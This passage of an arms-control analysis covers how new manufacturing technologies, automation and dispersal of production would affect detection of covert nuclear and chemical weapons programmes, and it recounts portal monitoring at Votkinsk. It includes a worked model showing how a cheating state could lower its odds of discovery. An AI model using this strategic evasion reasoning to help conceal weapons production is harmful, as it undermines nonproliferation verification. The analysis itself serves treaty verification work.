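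3D printing has advanced since then. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) describes a clear shift over the previous five years from making prototypes to regular production in many industries, with a much wider range of metals and other materials. It also notes that printers had become cheaper and easier to use. A state could plausibly print some centrifuge parts today instead of ordering them. Analysts who track purchases would lose useful evidence, but the plant would still leave other traces.

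### Laser enrichment

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colours of light. In laser enrichment, a finely tuned laser acts mainly on one isotope, so equipment can separate it from the other. Advocates have promised for decades that this would cost less, use less energy and need less space than any earlier method. According to a project page for Kemp's research at MIT, these same qualities make some people fear that bomb material will become harder to detect.

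The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2026), licensed the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant on 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review. Global Laser Enrichment plans to build the plant in Paducah, Kentucky, to recover usable uranium from old stocks of depleted uranium. According to the NRC, the company has been running a test loop in North Carolina that has progressed from laboratory scale to an industrial-sized separator.

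The plant does not exist yet, and *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the company aims to start production in 2030 but has not made a final investment decision on the $1.76 billion project. The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, which is 120 times the capacity of the example plant that makes ten significant quantities of HEU. A project on that scale may eventually show whether laser enrichment is economical, but it will not show how small a plant could be or whether a state with far less money and expertise could build one.

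If laser enrichment halves the electricity needed per SWU, as promised, a plant making one significant quantity a year might draw 15 to 100 kW, compared with 30 to 200 kW for a centrifuge plant. Both loads are too ordinary to stand out to a verifier looking at heat or power lines. The move from diffusion to centrifuges had already removed most of what satellites could see.

Purchases would change more, because a laser programme would need different equipment from the centrifuge rotors, bearings and frequency converters that analysts have spent decades learning to recognise in orders. A verifier who thinks only of centrifuges could overlook a laser programme even with good purchase records. Electromagnetic enrichment in Iraq caught inspectors out in a similar way, since hardly anyone was looking for it.

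Uranium dust would still be useful evidence, because a laser plant also handles uranium and could contaminate its surroundings. The dust might include extremely depleted uranium, like the samples that pointed to electromagnetic or laser separation in Iraq. A laser plant that removed less of the uranium-235 would not leave such distinctive dust, and inspectors would have to get inside first.

The indirect effects of the Paducah project may matter more than the plant itself. In 1960 American officials worried about open, commercial centrifuge research in West Germany and the Netherlands. Khan later took his designs from the company that grew out of that research. If a laser plant succeeds commercially, other governments will at least know that the method works at scale. Union Carbide once estimated that knowledge of foreign work can save years.

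### Compact chemical reactors

Chemical plants have traditionally made many products in batches, by filling a tank, letting the reaction finish and emptying it. In a continuous-flow reactor, the ingredients run steadily through narrow channels and react on the way. The reactor holds very little at any moment but can run for a long time, so a small unit may produce as much as a far larger tank.

Smaller equipment affects the building more than any other signature a verifier might use. If the equipment fits in a laboratory, inspectors and satellite analysts have less to recognise, and an accidental leak would release less because the site holds less material. Changes in heat and electricity use matter little, because neither was ever a good way to tell a weapons plant from other chemical plants.

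Compact reactors are a greater worry for small quantities than for arsenals, because their size still limits their output. A reactor that made one kilogram an hour without stopping would take more than 11 years to produce 100 tonnes, and a military arsenal needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes. To build an arsenal in a reasonable time, a state would need many reactors or larger ones, along with storage, munitions and a large supply of starting chemicals, all of which leave traces.

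The OPCW's advisers have considered flow chemistry combined with 3D printing. Brockmann told them in 2022 that researchers were printing very small reactors, which could help someone conceal a secret laboratory. But the printed materials could not withstand every chemical, and hardly anyone had tested how printed equipment performed. He thought the extra difficulties might make it not worth the effort. The board agreed that printing did not pose an imminent chemical or biological weapons threat, and recommended that the OPCW keep watching it.

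A year later, the board was somewhat more concerned, noting in its 2023 report that the available materials now included chemical-resistant polymers and that users could print components for chemical reactors. This weakens one of Brockmann's reasons for reassurance, but not the others. Still, the subject has not become a priority. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), the board heard a briefing on moving from batch to flow production in May 2024, but none of its five recommendations concerned flow reactors. It asked instead for a working group on artificial intelligence.

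Chemical analysis should still work on the product of a small reactor. At the 2022 session, the Australian defence scientist Simon Ovenden reported that his team had made the nerve agent VX by four methods, taken 72 samples and identified 73 chemical markers that helped to tell the methods apart. Some impurities in an earlier set of samples came from the starting chemicals, so they might also help to trace a supplier. These were early results, and a new process could leave a pattern that no laboratory has on file, but using smaller equipment would not by itself remove such markers.

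Inspectors need a sample to use this evidence, and they seldom take one. Before the pandemic, the OPCW normally carried out about 241 industry inspections a year, but since 2009 only about ten a year had included sampling and analysis. Inspectors took no samples on industry visits in the two years before March 2022. If chemical plants become harder to judge by their appearance, inspectors will have to sample more of them. More sampling would help only at declared plants, though. Inspectors would need a challenge inspection to reach an undeclared laboratory, and the OPCW had never carried one out by March 2022.

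## Whether automation and dispersal hide production

A state could also try to hide production by automating it, so that fewer people know the secret, or by splitting one plant into several smaller ones. Neither change reduces the amount of uranium or chemicals that a weapon needs. But the two changes affect different traces, and a state that made both could gain much more than from either one.

### What machines can do without people

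In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next one. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the operator's robots carry them out, day and night. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a working group of its scientific advisers, cites a count of 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. The group found that automated laboratories were used mostly in advanced research, but expected ready-made equipment to spread their use.

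The group's head, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, told the advisers in April 2025 that a language model could propose a way to make a chemical and robots could then make it without human intervention, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). Producing a military arsenal takes far more than making a laboratory sample, and people would still have to stock and repair the robots and remove the waste.

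Factories have removed people from some production lines, but seldom from the whole building. For more than two decades, the Japanese company Fanuc has let robots build other robots unattended for weeks at a time. In 2012 a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands used 128 robot arms and still needed several dozen workers a shift, about a tenth as many as its sister factory in China. Newer factories may need fewer workers. But shavers suit automation because a company makes millions of them, and a secret plant would have less chance to fix faults in its automated line.

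A weapons programme might also struggle to adapt. Montgomery thinks artificial intelligence could help a state develop centrifuge parts quickly. But he also points out that weapons programmes are complex and spread over many places, and that more complex systems are harder to reorganise around a new technology.

### Fewer people to talk, but the same waste

Automation matters to a verifier mainly because it reduces the number of people who could leak information. In the earlier illustration, cutting the staff from 300 to 30 lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 26% to 3%.

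A real programme would probably gain less. Centrifuges already run for long periods with little attention, and reprocessing plant operators work by remote control from behind thick shielding. The National Research Council's estimate of at least several hundred people was for a whole weapons programme. Robots on a production line do not replace the people who put up the building, buy the equipment, drive the lorries and approve the budget.

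Automation would leave inspectors with fewer workers to interview and, at a chemical plant, fewer to test for exposure. The physical signatures would remain, because an unstaffed plant takes in as much uranium and releases as much heat and gas as a staffed one.

Automation may also create digital traces. The OPCW working group suggested looking for unusual patterns of requests to chemical design services, and for customers who hide their identity when making sensitive requests. A cloud laboratory can keep records of every job, but a government that runs open-source software on its own computers leaves no such record with an outside company. Purchase records may also reveal less, because a cloud laboratory's customer does not have to buy the chemicals or equipment.

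No public study seems to have measured how much automation changes the chance of detecting a weapons plant. The working group expected automation to alter the traditional indicators of chemical weapons work but did not estimate by how much. The BACUS experiment tested a small plant rather than an automated one, and its detection results are classified. The group recommended practical exercises with automated laboratories, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

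### A model of dispersal

Splitting up a plant makes each site smaller, but it also gives a verifier more sites to find. A simple model helps to show which effect is larger. Suppose that discoveries happen at random, at a steady average rate, and that each source of danger to the secret adds to that rate. The total risk is then the average number of discoveries a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is:

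chance of discovery = 1 − exp(−total risk)

In a hypothetical example, a single plant has a 0.5 risk of exposure from its size, which covers its heat, electricity use, emissions and buildings. It has a further 0.05 risk simply because it is a site, and any site has staff, deliveries and neighbours. The 0.05 could represent 50 people who each have a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it.

Now split production among ten sites. Each has a tenth of the original size risk but keeps the full 0.05, because each needs its own guards, managers and deliveries. If automation cuts the number of people at a site from 50 to ten, the 0.05 falls to 0.01. All these numbers are invented for illustration:

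| Arrangement | Total risk per year | Chance that a verifier finds at least one site in a year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 42% | 94% |
| One automated plant | 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 | 40% | 92% |
| Ten sites that sensors can still detect | 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.0 | 63% | 99% |
| Ten sites too small for sensors to detect | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 39% | 92% |
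| Ten automated sites too small for sensors to detect | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 10% | 39% |

Dispersal raises the chance of discovery if sensors can still detect the sites, because the state keeps the original risk and adds nine new places where something can go wrong. Even if every site is too small for the sensors to detect, the chance of discovery falls only from 42% to 39%. Automating the single plant lowers it by about the same amount.

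Dispersal and automation together cut the chance of detection to about 10%. Dispersal removes the risk from size but multiplies the risk from people, which automation then reduces. If each hidden site has a 0.05 chance of being detected, 11 sites are as risky as the original plant, but if the chance is 0.01, it would take 55.

### How far to trust the model

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study of how to monitor a missile treaty, it was not feasible to measure objectively how likely a whole verification system was to detect a given violation. The model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but its percentages are therefore not forecasts.

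The risk of discovery that comes from a site's size matters most. For a centrifuge plant that makes ten significant quantities a year, this risk may already be close to zero. In that case, a single plant has a 5% chance of being discovered, while ten sites have a 39% chance that at least one is, so the state would do better to keep everything in one place. A 250 MW reactor is easier to find because of its size, but splitting it into ten 25 MW reactors would not remove that risk. Each would be about as powerful as the small reactor at Yongbyon, whose steam and warm water analysts can see from orbit.

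Dispersal helps hide production only when splitting a conspicuous plant into ten smaller ones would make each inconspicuous. This might be true of a very large centrifuge plant or a chemical plant built to supply an arsenal.

The fixed risk per site matters almost as much. If ten sites could share the original 50 people, with five at each, the total risk would stay at 0.05, giving only a 5% chance of discovery. Five people seem unlikely to be enough for a site that needs guarding and maintenance around the clock, but automation would make such small crews more feasible.

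The model also treats the sites as independent, although one security service would probably protect them all. Suppose this service is equally likely to be perfect, with no risk of detection at any site, or careless, with a risk of 0.1 at each. The average risk per site is still 0.05, but the chance of finding at least one of the ten hidden sites falls from 39% to 32%, because the verifier tends to find several or none.

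The calculation omits activities that all the sites share, so it understates the chance of discovery. Ten enrichment sites still need a supply of uranium hexafluoride and people who can turn the enriched uranium into a weapon. If these shared activities add 0.3 a year to the risk of discovery, the chance of discovery for ten hidden, automated sites rises from 10% to 33%.

### What one site reveals about the rest

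The 63% in the table is the chance of finding at least one of the ten sites, and each site accounts for only a tenth of the state's production. Dispersal looks much better for the cheating state when measured by the share of production a verifier can expect to find in a year without further leads. That share is 42% for a single plant, about 10% for ten detectable sites and 5% for ten that sensors miss.

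But one site can lead inspectors to others. They may find delivery records, identical machines from one supplier, or uranium that clearly came from elsewhere. If the first site gives them a 30% chance of finding each of the remaining nine, they will find nearly three more on average and have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the state has kept the sites separate enough to reduce the chance to 5% each, they will probably find none.

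A state can build ten copies of one design cheaply because its engineers have to solve each problem only once, but a verifier who has seen one copy then knows what to look for. A resemblance to Kangson helped reveal North Korea's new building at Yongbyon, and shared parts helped reveal the Khan network's customers. Using different designs, suppliers and staff for each site would avoid this, but it would cost more because engineers would have to solve many problems ten times.

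Automated sites might be easier to link to one another, since they would probably run the same control software and could keep detailed records of their work. This is speculative, and a careful operator could limit what each machine stores.

Dispersal can strain inspectors even when the government wants to help them. In Syria the OPCW has more than 100 suspected locations to visit. According to the OPCW's record, its head, Fernando Arias, told the advisers in April 2025 that the remaining weapons amounted to far less than the stock destroyed a decade earlier, but that the work was much harder. Sébastien Braha, his chief of cabinet, listed money, transport, security and staff among the constraints.

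### Following the feed

A verifier who cannot find ten small enrichment sites may still be able to monitor the uranium supply they share. A programme that makes ten significant quantities a year needs the same 44 to 72 tonnes of natural uranium however many sites it uses. Each of the ten sites would need only 4.4 to 7.2 tonnes, less than one standard cylinder a year, so there would be few deliveries to notice. But the full amount still has to come from mines, mills and a conversion plant, where it is concentrated in one place or a few.

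In the model, better monitoring of uranium adds to the shared risk. If it raised that risk from 0.3 to 1, the chance of discovery for the hidden, automated sites would rise from 33% to 67%. Splitting production further could not bring that chance below 63%.

Tracking mines works best against a programme that starts with natural uranium. If a state already has enriched uranium, inspectors have to track that stock instead.

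An arsenal of chemical weapons also needs a large supply of starting materials, but many of these have ordinary uses, and a producer may be able to choose among several. The OPCW working group suggested that the agency use artificial intelligence to look for gaps in the lists of chemicals that states must report. Tracking supplies is least useful for detecting a small biological programme, which needs very little growth medium.

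### Watching the machines

Verifiers could also monitor the machines that make weapons parts. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. Iran had to list the equipment it used to make centrifuge rotors and let the IAEA monitor it continuously. Inspectors could then follow centrifuge production before any centrifuges reached an enrichment plant. The arrangement ended in practice when inspectors lost access to the workshops in 2021.

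That agreement covered specialised equipment in one country. A wider system would have to deal with ordinary machine tools, 3D printers and laboratory robots, which companies own in enormous numbers. One approach would be to register the most capable machines and attach a tag that nobody can copy or move without leaving a mark. The National Research Council proposed tags for declared nuclear weapons and containers of bomb material, because an untagged one would be evidence of a violation. An unregistered machine could also be treated as evidence of a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what it had made.

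Some manufacturers fit machine tools with sensors that lock the machine if anyone moves it. The sensors help to keep an exported tool with its approved buyer, but they do not show what the buyer makes with it. To learn that, a verifier would need the design files for the parts or a record of how the machine moved while making them, which are often a company's most valuable secrets.

False alarms would be a further burden, since a legitimate aircraft supplier may well make thin, precise metal cylinders.

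Registration would also miss machines that people build for themselves. In 2025, Nadya Peek of the University of Washington described one such machine, her laboratory's Jubilee, to the OPCW's advisers. Jubilee is an open-source machine that changes its own tools, and scientists use it to automate experiments. Its parts are easy to obtain, and many are 3D-printed. Jubilee cannot replace the heavy equipment that makes centrifuge rotors, but it shows why registration would probably work better for large industrial machines than for small laboratory ones.

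### The gate at Votkinsk

A factory's products have to leave the site whether people or robots make them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought perimeter portal monitoring, a permanent watch on a site's fence and exits, might suit plants too sensitive for inspectors to enter often. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this method under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

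The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Their second stages differed in length, measuring 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

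The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. When a railway wagon big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile at random and have its canister opened.

Those openings were a modest check by themselves. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year and four had been SS-20s, inspectors opening eight at random would have had about a 35% chance of finding one. Imaging every missile would raise the chance considerably, which is why the American government considered the X-ray system, CargoScan, essential.

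The first 24 inspectors arrived in July 1988. By June 1989 they had traffic gates, television cameras and infrared sensors that measured passing vehicles, but CargoScan was still not working, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The monitoring equipment also needed staff, and a contractor supplied 23 people, including engineers, technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks.

A dispute over CargoScan nearly ended the arrangement. Soviet officials worried that its images could reveal secrets of the permitted SS-25, and they had questions about data storage and X-ray safety. In March 1990 they sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors measured the wagons by hand and had one canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Specialists from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk and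 agreed on changes to the procedures. The system was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. An annex published by Scoop required both sides to end it by the day the treaty expired, in December 2009. Permanent monitoring of a sensitive factory had thus lasted more than 21 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union.

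### Why other factories would be harder

Votkinsk was an unusually favourable case because the inspectors knew where the plant was and were looking for a missile too large to leave except by rail or heavy vehicle. By contrast, 25 kg of HEU metal takes up less than 1.5 litres, so inspectors guarding against its removal would have to check every vehicle and bag.

Under the same treaty, Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, watched a rocket motor plant where 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. They had to measure only the vehicles large enough to carry a stage of the banned Pershing II missile. Searching 500 vehicles for 20 minutes each would have taken about 167 hours, nearly every hour of the week.

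The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the two posts cost the United States, in 1990 dollars:

| | Inspecting Votkinsk | Hosting Soviet inspectors at Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | $45–50 million | $105–110 million |
| Each year | $10–20 million | $20–30 million |

CargoScan cost about $40 million, including development. Hosting cost more than inspecting, partly because the United States improved communications security around Magna so that the visitors could not collect unrelated information. A host also has to escort inspectors whenever they leave their quarters. At Votkinsk, the Americans lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day in advance to go out.

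Permanent monitoring is too expensive to use everywhere. Even at the lowest yearly figure for Votkinsk, monitoring the roughly 1,300 places that the IAEA inspects would cost $13 billion a year in 1990 dollars, and 30 inspectors at each would require a staff of 39,000. Simpler equipment and remote cameras could greatly reduce both numbers, but someone would still have to respond when a vehicle looked suspicious.

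Companies would object too. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that inspections could expose trade secrets as well as military ones and disrupt normal work. It also asked whether some inspections would be constitutional, and the Congressional Budget Office pointed to the U.S. Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. These objections would be stronger for a modern factory that makes thousands of different parts for private customers than for a missile plant with one government buyer.

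Gate monitoring is also limited to plants that the verifier has found. But like other inspections of declared sites, it can force a cheating state to build secret ones, and in the model each secret site adds its own 0.05.

Permanent monitoring is therefore most promising at the few plants that many others depend on, such as those that convert uranium for enrichment or make centrifuge rotors. Monitoring there could detect material or parts on their way to ten hidden sites as easily as to one. A state could build a secret conversion plant or rotor workshop to avoid this monitoring, but it would then have to hide that facility too.
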